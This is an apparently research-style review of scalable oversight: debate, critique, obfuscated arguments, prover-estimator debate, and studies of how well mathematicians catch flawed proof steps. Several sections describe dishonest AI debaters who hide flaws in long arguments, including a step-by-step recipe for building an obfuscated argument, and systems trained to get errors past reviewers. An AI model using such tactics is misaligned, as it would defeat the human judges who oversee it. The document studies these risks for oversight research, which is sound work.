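# How well experts find the single flawed step in long proofs and codebases

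## Why anyone would ask a human to check a single step

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research about supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too hard for people to check in full. Mathematical proofs and computer programs are its clearest test cases. Both can run to thousands of steps, and one bad step can ruin the whole. Several proposals in the field rest on the hope that a person who cannot check all of such work can still judge a single step once it is pointed out.

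De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, reports that Anthropic used parallel AI agents to build a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, to get through it. If a second AI system read the compiler and flagged one line as wrong, the reviewer could check that line in perhaps ten minutes. This would help only if the reviewer could reach a reliable conclusion in that time.

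Proofs and programs are a favourable test of whether humans can check a single step. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls such tasks "crisp", because experts reliably agree on what is correct, and contrasts them with "fuzzy" tasks such as deciding what a research paper implies. If checking one step does not work for proofs and code, it is unlikely to work for fuzzier tasks.

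### Debate and critique

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems should argue in front of a human. Both receive the same question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the human decides which said the most true and useful things. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues leave that claim to be tested by experiment, case by case.

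An invented example shows the narrowing. A town asks an AI whether its reservoir will last the 90 days until the rains. The AI says yes, in ten steps:

1. The reservoir holds 900,000 cubic metres when full.
2. It is 80% full, so it holds 720,000 now.
3. The pumps cannot reach the bottom 70,000, which leaves 650,000.
4. The town has 20,000 people.
5. At 200 litres each, they use 4,000 cubic metres a day.
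6. Farms take another 1,000, which makes 5,000.
7. Evaporation takes 5 millimetres a day off a surface of 500,000 square metres, which is 250 cubic metres.
8. The reservoir therefore loses 5,250 cubic metres a day.
9. At that rate 650,000 cubic metres last about 124 days.
10. 124 is more than 90, so the water lasts.

A second system argues that the water will run out. It accepts the figures as they stand after step 5 but rejects the daily total in step 8, so the judge doesn't have to check steps 1 to 5. It also accepts the farms' share and that 5,000 and 250 make 5,250, which leaves only step 7. The judge multiplies 0.005 metres by 500,000 square metres and gets 2,500 instead of 250. With that figure, the reservoir loses 7,500 cubic metres a day and runs dry after about 87 days.

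This helps more with longer arguments, because each round can halve what is left. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the primes in a large range. One system, Alice, states the total for the whole range and the total for its lower half. If the total for the range is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. The other system, Bob, says which half, and Alice must then split that half the same way. For a range of about a million numbers, twenty rounds lead to a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime, with some adding and subtracting along the way. This assumes that Bob can tell which half is false. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) explains that the flaw in an obfuscated argument may lie in a subclaim that is easy to produce and extremely hard to refute.

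Debate is mainly a training method. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), human judges read the debate, or some output from it, and their verdict decides the AI systems' rewards. Human judgements are expensive, so in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) look for versions of debate that need a fixed number of them, however long the work is. Their motivating example is a model that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert has time to read every draft carefully. They hope to check such work by "querying human judgements for only a single step of such a computation". *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the contest with a joint effort to reduce a disagreement to a crux simple enough for a weaker judge to verify.

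In critique, one model comments on a piece of work and a human judges the comments. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained at OpenAI to attach each comment to a quoted passage of the answer under review. In the paper's illustration, a user wants a function that opens files only from a folder called "/safedir", and the code tests whether a file's full path starts with those characters. The critic objects that someone could give another folder a similar name. A folder called "/safedir2" would indeed pass the test, and a reader who had missed the problem can confirm it in a minute. But if a comment is mistaken, the human has to find that out alone, whereas in a debate the other side can point out the flaw in the objection.

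### Detecting, locating and judging

"Checking" covers three tasks. Detecting means concluding that an argument or program is wrong somewhere, locating means identifying which step is wrong, and judging a step means deciding correctly whether a given step is sound and whether its failure matters. A flawed step here is a single inference or piece of code whose failure makes the whole argument or program wrong.

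A reviewer can manage one of these tasks and fail at another. Suppose a retired water engineer remembers a summer like this one, when the reservoir ran dry in under three months. She knows that the ten-step calculation is wrong, but not where. Her objection is global, meaning that it shows a bad step exists without identifying it, as a counterexample does in mathematics. (A local objection identifies the step.) An accountant reads all ten lines and accepts them, because 250 looks plausible among the other numbers. When he is shown step 7 alone and asked to do the multiplication, he gets it right at once. The mayor sees that the figure in step 7 should be 2,500, but she dismisses the error because 2,250 cubic metres is very little in a reservoir that holds 650,000. She has found the error but misjudged its importance, because the loss recurs every day and exceeds 200,000 cubic metres over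 90 days.

People can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. A reader who rejects the reservoir argument because he distrusts the population figure is right only by luck. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that research on oversight has mostly counted correct verdicts and has paid far less attention to whether judges who reject a flawed solution have identified the flaw.

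People ask a human to check a single step because they expect judging a proposed error to be much easier than finding one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect this in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. Someone looking for an error has to search the whole solution, while someone assessing a proposed error only has to decide whether it is real and whether it invalidates the solution. They built an AI checker on this principle, in which one component proposes errors freely and another classifies each proposal as "not real", "minor" or "substantial". Whether an error counts as minor depends on how the work will be used, since a slip that is acceptable in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in working software.

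### False alarms

A false alarm is an objection to a sound step. A reviewer who objects to every step never misses an error, but the objections don't help anyone find it.

Long arguments make the problem worse because they contain so many sound steps. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps, one of them flawed, and a checker always catches the flawed step but also flags one sound step in a hundred. It will flag about 101 steps, 100 of them sound. A human asked to check one of these at random should expect to find nothing wrong.

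In debate, the system defending a false conclusion can attack any sound step in its opponent's argument, and it does best by choosing the step the judge is most likely to get wrong. The judge can accept a false argument by missing a real flaw, or reject a true one by believing a false objection. Because the verdict also sets the reward, making either mistake habitually trains the systems in the wrong direction. Bowkis and colleagues describe the problem of missed flaws, arguing that pressure to win human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

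Working programmers feel the cost as lost time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automatic code reviewer at OpenAI and give a formula for what a comment from it is worth:

$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the comment is right, $S$ is what a real catch saves, $V$ is the effort of having a person check the comment, and $F$ is the harm a mistaken comment does. As an invented example, suppose catching a real bug early saves five hours, checking a comment takes one hour, and a false comment wastes one more. If 30% of the comments are right, the team loses an average of twelve minutes per comment. If half are right, it gains an average of an hour per comment. A nitpick, a true complaint about something trivial, is not strictly a false alarm, but it takes up the reader's time in much the same way.

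Nie and colleagues worry instead about losing correct solutions to hard open problems. These are rare, and a checker that rejects one may have thrown away a discovery. They therefore cap the share of valid solutions the checker may reject, then maximize the share of invalid ones it rejects within that limit. By their reasoning about expert time, if one candidate in twenty is valid, an expert with no filter reads twenty for each valid one. A filter that rejects 80% of the invalid candidates and 10% of the valid ones cuts that to about five.

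### What counts as a step in a proof

In a formal proof, written for a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, the program checks every step against fixed rules. Ordinary written proofs have no such fixed unit. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, treats a written proof as a sequence of steps and counts a step as valid if its assertion $a$ follows from the right materials:

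$$\Gamma \cup \Sigma \vdash_{\mathcal{T}} a$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the set of statements from the proof that are still in force at that point, $\Sigma$ is the set of non-trivial results from elsewhere, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the background of trivial facts and ordinary logic.

The step "since p divides ab, p divides a or b" relies on Euclid's lemma, which requires p to be prime. If the author fixed p as a prime three pages earlier, and that assumption still holds, the step is sound. If p can be 4, the step fails, because 4 divides 2 × 6 but divides neither 2 nor 6. A judge therefore needs to see the earlier statements that the step draws on, and somebody has to choose which of those to show. *ProofGap* (2026), a set of test problems for step-by-step checking, adds the condition that each check should match a step a reader can identify in the written proof, not an arbitrary fragment of a formal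 derivation.

Authors leave out routine steps because nobody could read the result otherwise. Andersen (2020) notes in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* that mathematicians often do this on purpose. Aberdein (2022), in *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics*, relays the philosopher Don Fallis's distinction between three kinds of gap. A gap is "enthymematic" if the author worked through the details and then omitted them as unnecessary for the audience, and "untraversed" if the author never tried to verify every step. Both are often harmless. An "inferential" gap is always a mistake, because the claim does not follow in the way the author had in mind, but it can look exactly like the other two on the page.

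So an error can be something the proof leaves out. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which formalises proofs from Euclid's *Elements*, gives an example from Book III, Proposition 35. The theorem states that when two chords of a circle cross, the lengths of the two pieces of one have the same product as those of the other. Euclid proves this when both chords pass through the centre and when neither does, but he omits the case where only one does. The theorem is still true, and a reader could approve every sentence of the proof. To identify the fault, a critic would have to point to the missing case or to the unstated assumption that there are only two cases. Not everyone will agree that a given omission is a fault, and the same paper concedes that what counts as a gap is subjective.

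Omissions in a proof also cause false alarms. Sun describes an AI checker that refused to verify a research-level proof because the text did not state that a certain group was linear (roughly, a group of matrices). The argument needed this fact, but specialists in that area take it for granted.

### What counts as a step in a program

In code, a step is even less strictly defined. It can be a line, a function, or a proposed change to an existing codebase. But anyone can run code, so someone who objects to a line can supply an input that makes the program misbehave. The judge then needs very little expertise to assess the objection.

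But whether a program misbehaves depends on what it should do. In formal methods, the mathematical approach to verifying software, code is "correct" if it conforms to a specification, a separate description of the properties it should have. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives the example of a function called "inc", short for increment, that subtracts one. The function is correct because its specification requires only that it take an integer and return an integer. A reviewer who objects is surely right about what the author wanted, but whether the objection is a false alarm depends on whether the code is judged against that intent or against the specification.

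Some flaws never show up as a wrong output. De Moura imagines an encryption library that passes every test, but whose running time, which an eavesdropper can measure, varies slightly with the secret key. The line responsible is an error because the library is required to run in constant time. For a voting system or a medical device, he adds, the specification encodes values as well as logic, so someone has to decide what "correct" means before anyone can check a step against it.

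A program can also omit a case, as Euclid did. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a compression program with machine-checked proofs for compressing and decompressing data. Nobody had stated a requirement for the part that reads archive files, or proved anything about it. That part never compared the size stated in an archive's header with the file's actual size, so a 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes could crash it.

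### What different kinds of evidence can measure

Theory can establish under what conditions a search through a long argument must end at the flawed step, provided the players make no mistakes. Observing and interviewing mathematicians can show how they read proofs and which parts they skip, but not how much they miss. Histories of published proofs that turned out to be wrong can show what kinds of error get past referees, but not how often, because nobody knows how many wrong proofs remain undetected. Formalisation, which means rewriting a proof so that a proof assistant can check it, comes closest to a full count of the errors in a particular proof. Expert audits of AI-written proofs can measure how often those proofs fail and how far the experts agree.

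Measuring an actual miss rate requires planted errors, which experimenters insert so that they know what reviewers should have found. However, planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Guided checks, in which the reviewer knows what kind of flaw to look for or where to look, bear most directly on the hope that a human can usefully check a single step, since they can measure both how much a pointer helps and how often a bad pointer misleads. Software that failed after review or audit shows what reviewers miss under ordinary budgets and deadlines. Cases where someone hid a flaw on purpose can show how reviewers do against an author who has studied their habits. Such an author is the closest available stand-in for an AI system whose training has rewarded it for getting errors past reviewers.

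## Theory: when a search through a long argument can end at the flawed step

Suppose a proof has $n$ steps, one of them flawed, and a reviewer checks $k$ steps chosen at random. The flawed step is among them with probability $k/n$. If the reviewer recognises the flaw with probability $d$ when looking straight at it, the chance of catching it is

$$\frac{k}{n}\,d$$

A reviewer who recognises four flaws in five and checks 20 steps at random in a 1,000-step argument has a 1.6% chance of finding its single flaw. For an even chance, the reviewer would need to check 625 steps, which would take over 100 hours at ten minutes a step. A reviewer who checked all 1,000 steps would still miss the flaw one time in five.

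Random checks work much better on an argument that can fail only if many steps are wrong. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps had to be wrong before the conclusion failed, the same 20 checks would find at least one wrong step about 81% of the time.

### What a guide adds

In debate, one side acts as a guide to the flaw, and ten halvings take 1,000 steps down to one. If the guide picks the right half with probability $g$ each time, the chance of catching the flaw is

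$$d\,g^{10}$$

With $d$ still at 0.8, the results are:

| Guide picks the right half | 1,000 steps (10 halvings) | 1,000,000 steps (20 halvings) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 72% | 65% |
| 95% | 48% | 29% |
| 90% | 28% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.08% | 0.00008% |

A guide who picks halves by coin toss finds the flaw exactly as often as checking one step at random. With a good guide, the argument's length matters little, because an argument a thousand times longer needs only ten more choices. The formula includes the judge's accuracy once and the guide's ten times. A judge who never missed a flaw would therefore raise the chance of finding it from 48% to 60%, while a guide who was right 99% of the time would raise it to 72%.

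### False alarms and extra reviewers

Now take 1,000 arguments, 100 of them flawed, and a guide who is right 95% of the time. The judge catches the flaw in 48 of the flawed arguments. If he also rejects 5% of the 900 sound ones, that adds 45 false alarms, so only about half of his rejections are right. In general, if a share $b$ of arguments are flawed, the judge catches a share $c$ of those, and he rejects a share $f$ of the sound ones, then the share of rejections that are right is

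$$\frac{bc}{bc+(1-b)f}$$

If only 1% of the arguments were flawed, the chance that an argument he rejects is flawed would fall to about 9%. His acceptance is also weak evidence that an argument is sound. He accepts 52 flawed arguments and 855 sound ones, so an accepted argument has a 5.7% chance of being flawed, compared with 10% before the check.

The obvious remedy is more reviewers. If each catches half of all flaws and their misses are unrelated, two catch 75% and five catch 97%. But reviewers tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, so that each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching one, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Each reviewer still catches half of all flaws on average. Two reviewers now catch 59% and five catch 70%, because the later ones mostly find easy flaws that somebody has already found. With $m$ reviewers the share caught is

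$$1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-d)^m\right]$$

where the average runs over flaws of differing difficulty. For a given average $d$, the more $d$ varies from flaw to flaw, the less each extra reviewer adds. If some flaws are invisible to everyone, no number of reviewers will find them.

Adding reviewers may increase false alarms. If five reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of sound arguments, independently of one another, and one objection is enough to reject, the panel rejects 23% of sound arguments.

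### Debate between perfect players

If the guide never errs, the judge has very little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little. They treat a computation as a circuit, a network of tiny logical operations called gates, each of which takes two bits and returns one. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, either accepts her record or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of the gate, then looks up three bits in the record: that gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with $s$ gates, the total is at most

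$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. A circuit of about a million gates needs 23, and 20 of those only tell the judge where to look. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that any problem debate can settle efficiently can be settled with a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

This is the best case for checking a single step. It assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, so Bob finds the bad gate however hard that is, and that the judge never misreads a gate.

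### The obfuscated argument problem

Real debaters have limited time and computing power. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found out how much these limits matter when they ran debates between people on physics questions, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges were online workers who qualified by answering five critical-reasoning questions correctly and getting at least one easy physics problem wrong. These criteria were meant to select people who could follow an argument but would find the debate questions hard.

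The researchers solved some of the early problems. When dishonest debaters gave evasive answers, the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and objections. Dishonest debaters also used ambiguous words and chose a meaning later, so the researchers let the opponent question the speaker's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement.

Barnes and Christiano had no solution for what they called obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long one with a fatal flaw that neither side can locate, even though the honest side knows that the conclusion is false. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The question is whether it has any prime factors (other than itself), and the debate runs like this:

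1. The honest debater runs a primality test, a fast procedure that can show a number to be composite without finding its factors. She argues that a certain lemma is true, and that the lemma implies the test is always right when it calls a number composite.
2. The dishonest debater picks a number X, chosen so that both debaters think his next two claims equally likely to be true. He claims that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it.
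3. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she can't say which. If she could reliably tell, she would be able to factor RSA-2048.
4. The dishonest debater replies that he is in the same position. Her proof must contain a mistake, he says, but he can't tell whether it is in the lemma or in what she infers from it.
5. They move on to smaller claims, and each says the same thing again.

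At every stage the judge sees one debater defend a claim and the other say it has a small chance of being wrong. Every step he checks in the honest argument will be correct, and so will nearly every step he checks in the dishonest one. In the formula, $g$ is 0.5, and narrowing the search to a single candidate factor would take about a thousand halvings.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat a debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding a mistake in a short proof about primality is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart.

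#### How to build one

A dishonest debater can follow their recipe without knowing where his argument goes wrong, or even whether his answer is false. He picks a sub-claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The sub-claim must be substantial enough to support his answer and must sound like something an honest debater would say. He then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies his answer, and defends both claims in the same way.

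The town reservoir example shows why this works. Suppose the water will run out, and a debater wants to argue that it will last. Nobody knows whether the reservoir's floor is mostly clay, so he claims that it is, and that if it is, the water will last. Exactly one of these claims is false. If the floor is mostly clay, the second claim is false, because the water runs out anyway. If it isn't, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. He can then split each claim using another unknown fact. Barnes and Christiano show that exactly one of the resulting four claims is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each has a less than 0.1% chance of being the false one.

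#### Why honest arguments look similar

A judge who distrusts every long argument in which all the steps must hold would also distrust many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano drew some honest arguments as trees, in which each claim branches into the claims that support it. With less than half of the tree filled in, each already had around 30 nodes. At the ends of the branches, where the judge has to decide, the two sides gave very close answers, with the largest gap between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

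A rough calculation explains this demand. If an argument rests on 60 independent claims and each is 96% likely to be true, the chance that all of them hold is 9%, so a judge with that much confidence in every claim should still reject the argument. The chance rises to 55% if each claim is 99% likely to be true, and to 94% if each is 99.9% likely.

The evidence for the problem consists of worked examples. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied. They didn't measure how often such arguments misled judges, and they hadn't systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. Later debate experiments with human judges have mostly measured whether debate makes verdicts more accurate. Barnes and Christiano also point out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years, so a flaw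 can go undetected even when the author is honest.

They concluded that people can trust a long argument only if a random search would find a flaw if there were one. The argument must be either short enough or so robust that it fails only when many steps are wrong.

### Turning a global objection into a local one

In an obfuscated argument, the honest debater has only a global objection. The mathematician Terence Tao has blogged about the corresponding distinction between local and global errors in papers.

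Some global objections lead to the bad step quickly. Suppose someone offers a 1,000-line proof that $n^2+n+41$ is prime for every whole number $n$, with each line meant to follow from the one before. The formula fails at $n=40$, where it gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. A critic can put 40 into line 500. If the line is then false, there is an error in the first half, and if it is true, there is one in the second. Even a critic who starts with no idea where the flaw is can repeat the test on the half with the error and, after about ten tests, reach a step that goes from a true line to a false one. Programmers often find bugs the same way, by following one failing input through the code until a value goes wrong.

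The primality test shows that RSA-2048 has factors without producing one, so it doesn't help the honest debater find the flawed step. If she had a factor, she could immediately refute "there is no prime factor below X" or "there is none above X". The physics debaters had a similar difficulty. Barnes and Christiano explain that experts often know an answer from experience or through concepts that a layperson lacks, and their reasons can have a very different structure from the argument they need to refute. An expert can therefore be justifiably 90% sure that an argument is wrong without being able to help locate the flaw.

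### Writing out every step

The 2023 proposal for doubly-efficient debate prevents obfuscation by making the first debater, Alice, write out the whole computation in steps that a human could judge. The other debater, Bob, then points to one step, and the judge makes at most one judgement about it, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains. Bob can find the flawed step because he can go through all of them and predict what a human would say about each. The honest side needs only slightly more computing power than it takes to solve the problem.

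This would be easy for a proof of 1,000 written steps, provided that Bob predicts human judgements well, but it becomes impractical when the human-readable version is enormous. An AI system may reach an answer by shortcuts it learned in training, and spelling those out for a person could take more steps than anyone can write. Suppose a solution takes 1,000 AI steps, each of which expands into 1,000 human-sized ones. Writing it all out takes a million steps. If Bob first names one suspicious AI step and Alice expands only that one, she writes 2,000 steps in total. But Bob then has to know which AI step is wrong, and Alice can again obfuscate by filling her list with answers that neither of them can check, one of them false.

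*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a remedy that works in some cases but not others. Bob gives Alice a related problem in which he has hidden a solution. If she can't solve it, she probably can't solve problems of that kind, so the judge has reason to distrust her answers.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have the prover locate the mistake. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round, and human judgement decides the last round. Alice earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's error, and the reward grows with the size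 of the error.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she splits that subclaim the same way and picks again, he is off by about 0.01. Alice earns almost nothing because she can't find the flaw in her own argument either, whereas in ordinary debate not knowing where it was would have protected her.

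The cost is that Bob can also attack a true claim by spreading doubt thinly over its parts. For Alice to win when she is honest, her argument must be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Let $z$ be the list of correct answers to the subclaims, $z'$ a list that contains random errors, and $M$ the rule that turns such a list into a verdict on the main claim. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

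$$\Pr[z'_i \neq z_i] \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[M(z') \neq M(z)] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

An argument is robust when $\rho$ is small. The definition allows the errors to be related in any way, so it covers cases where many subclaims fail together.

Suppose a claim about a drug holds if most of 300 studies support it, and 200 do. At least 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. An opponent who wants to remove it every time, while keeping the chance that any one study is wrong as low as possible, would pick 50 of the 200 at random. Each study is then wrong with probability ¼ and the verdict always changes, so $\rho$ is 4. In a proof where all 1,000 steps must hold, the opponent needs to make only one step wrong, picked at random. Each step is wrong with probability 1/1,000 and the conclusion always fails, so $\rho$ is 1,000.

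#### What the theorem proves

The main theorem in the prover-estimator paper has two parts. First, if Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can get an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{\,t+1}$ over $t$ rounds, whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, a Bob with somewhat more computing power can limit her average reward to $1/\rho^{\,t+1}$ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. Alice therefore doesn't benefit from lying on average. Only the first part requires stability, so an unstable argument can cause the judge to reject a true claim but doesn't give a liar an advantage.

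An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake and are now co-authors.

The theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. Bob's size also grows with $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, a factor of 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds such a Bob. Guan and Hou tried this with two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model on reading-comprehension questions, and the training didn't produce truthful play. They argue that the model's small size was not the only cause. But the model was so small that it sometimes failed to output a valid probability before training, so the result is weak evidence about much larger models.

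The theorem also assumes that human judgement is an oracle, a black box that correctly answers any question simple enough to reach it. In the terms used earlier, $d$ is 1 and there are no false alarms. The doubly-efficient protocol can handle a judge whose answers vary at random, because the verifier can repeat a question and estimate the probability of each answer, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic mistakes for future work.

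### A simpler protocol and a limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, so he doesn't need to know which one is false. He calculates the odds of picking each subclaim from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on the one he picks.

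In one example, Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim. If no more than half actually do, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she cites, so checking one of them at random exposes her with probability at least ¼. If she instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single misdescribed paper would remove the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the rules, this argument is too sensitive to a single error, so she loses.

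Over $t$ rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-t}$. With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, that is 1 in 64. Picking at random among 99 subclaims each round could lower it to 1 in 970,299. At 1 in 64 per debate, repeating the debate 200 times would catch Alice at least once about 96% of the time.

That figure assumes a perfect judge. If he wrongly rejected a random 5% of sound final claims, an honest Alice would almost certainly lose at least one of the 200 debates, so he would have to consider how often she loses rather than whether she ever loses. An honest Alice would lose 5% of debates and a dishonest one might lose only about 6.5%. It would take thousands of debates to tell those rates apart reliably.

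Li and colleagues also prove a matching limit. If human judgement is a black box, then any checker who is right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ needs at least

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^{\,t}$$

questions, even with an honest Bob helping. For an all-must-hold proof of 1,000 steps, being right 90% of the time takes at least 800. The count includes questions that Bob answers for himself by predicting the human's view, so it limits the total work and not the judge's time. An AI system could handle 800 such questions easily, but an argument with a trillion steps would be another matter.

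The same paper describes related work by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), whose method uses no second debater. The method works when the computation still gives the right result even if a small fraction of the human answers are corrupted, or when those answers have a special algebraic structure.

### How common are stable arguments?

How useful these results are depends on how many true claims have a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are fairly optimistic about fields like empirical science and law, where people combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. They expect $\rho$ to be small there, and Alice needs to find only one stable argument, even if many unstable ones exist. Li and colleagues add that people should distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step and collapses if one judgement is wrong.

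Barnes and Christiano were more pessimistic in 2020, believing that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough. Their honest debaters might have done better by looking for several independent lines of evidence. The question is still open in the published theory.

Mathematical proofs do worse by this measure, because a single flawed step invalidates the whole proof. Proving a theorem in three separate ways doesn't lower $\rho$. If each proof has 1,000 steps, an opponent can spoil one random step in each, and $\rho$ is still 1,000. Many programs have the same weakness, since one bad line can let an attacker in. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to supply machine-checked Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and using prover-estimator debate for the fuzzier ones.

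## Observation: how mathematicians check proofs

To estimate how useful a single check is, we need to know $d$, the chance that a reader looking directly at a flawed step recognises the flaw. A value such as 0.8 is a guess until someone observes real readers checking proofs.

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they decided whether short arguments were valid. All eight did research and had refereed for journals, but none specialised in number theory, the subject of the arguments. Weber presented four of the arguments as students' attempts to prove that if 3 divides $n^2$, then 3 divides $n$. He presented another four as arguments a mathematician might submit to an expository journal. Three were sound, and he had written the fourth himself with a false step in it. The mathematicians had 45 minutes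 for the second set, and only two finished.

### Clear errors in short proofs

Weber's flawed argument sets out to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. In outline:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes.
2. Multiply them all together and add 4. The result also leaves remainder 1.
3. Every number that leaves remainder 1 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 1.
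4. None of the listed primes divides the result, because each divides the product but not the 4.
5. This is a contradiction, so there are infinitely many.

Step 3 is false. The number 9 leaves remainder 1, but its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3. All eight readers rejected the argument. The theorem itself is true, so they had to find a fault in the argument rather than a counterexample to the conclusion.

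In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) reused this argument and the four student attempts, and added an argument about the integral of $1/x$. Their readers were 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University. Cameras built into the screen tracked eye movements, so the readers could work alone and in silence. The table shows how many readers in the two studies accepted each argument as valid.

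| Argument | 8 mathematicians (2008) | 12 mathematicians (2012) | 18 undergraduates (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student attempt with muddled cases | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Student attempt that assumes its conclusion | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Infinitely many primes, with a false step | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Student attempt, sound but awkward | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Student attempt that omits a justification | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Integral of $1/x$ | not used | 6 | 11 |

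The mathematicians gave 60 verdicts on the three arguments with clear errors and never accepted any of the arguments. The undergraduates accepted them in 28 of 54 verdicts, about what coin tosses would produce.

This is good evidence that experts can see a plain error in a short proof, but weaker evidence of how often they miss one, since only 20 mathematicians read the argument with the false step. If mathematicians missed such a flaw 10% of the time, all 20 would still get it right in about one experiment in eight. The tables also count only verdicts, so they don't separate readers who rejected the argument for a bad reason from those who identified step 3 as the error.

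The mathematicians did worse on the sound student proof, which 6 of the 20 rejected. The only one in Weber's study to reject it disliked the awkward opening lines. One in Inglis and Alcock's study complained that the student had most of the ingredients but hadn't put them in the right order or explained them. Neither pointed to a false step. If rejections over style count as false alarms, the false-alarm rate was 30%, though on a single proof.

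### How readers accept a step

Weber's recordings also show how readers deal with individual steps. Between them, his eight readers met 225 assertions whose validity they could reasonably judge:

| What the reader did | Assertions |
|---|---|
| Accepted it at once, without comment | 122 |
| Accepted it after some reasoning | 77 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |

Readers worked out what amounted to a proof for only 15 of the 199 assertions they accepted. They gave an informal reason for another 33 and relied on examples for 19. The remaining ten explanations fitted no category.

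Some of the examples nearly amounted to a proof. One reader, puzzled by a claim about sums of divisors, tried the number 8. He noticed that its divisors pair off, 1 with 8 and 2 with 4, with one of each pair below the square root of 8, and saw that this would happen with other numbers too. Weber counts seven cases of this kind. In six others, the reader looked for a counterexample and didn't find one. In four, the reader spotted a pattern in a run of examples, and in two, the reader tried a single example. In one of those two, the claim was that $3^a+1$ leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever $a$ is even. The reader worked out that $3^2+1$ is 10, said it seemed fine, and moved on.

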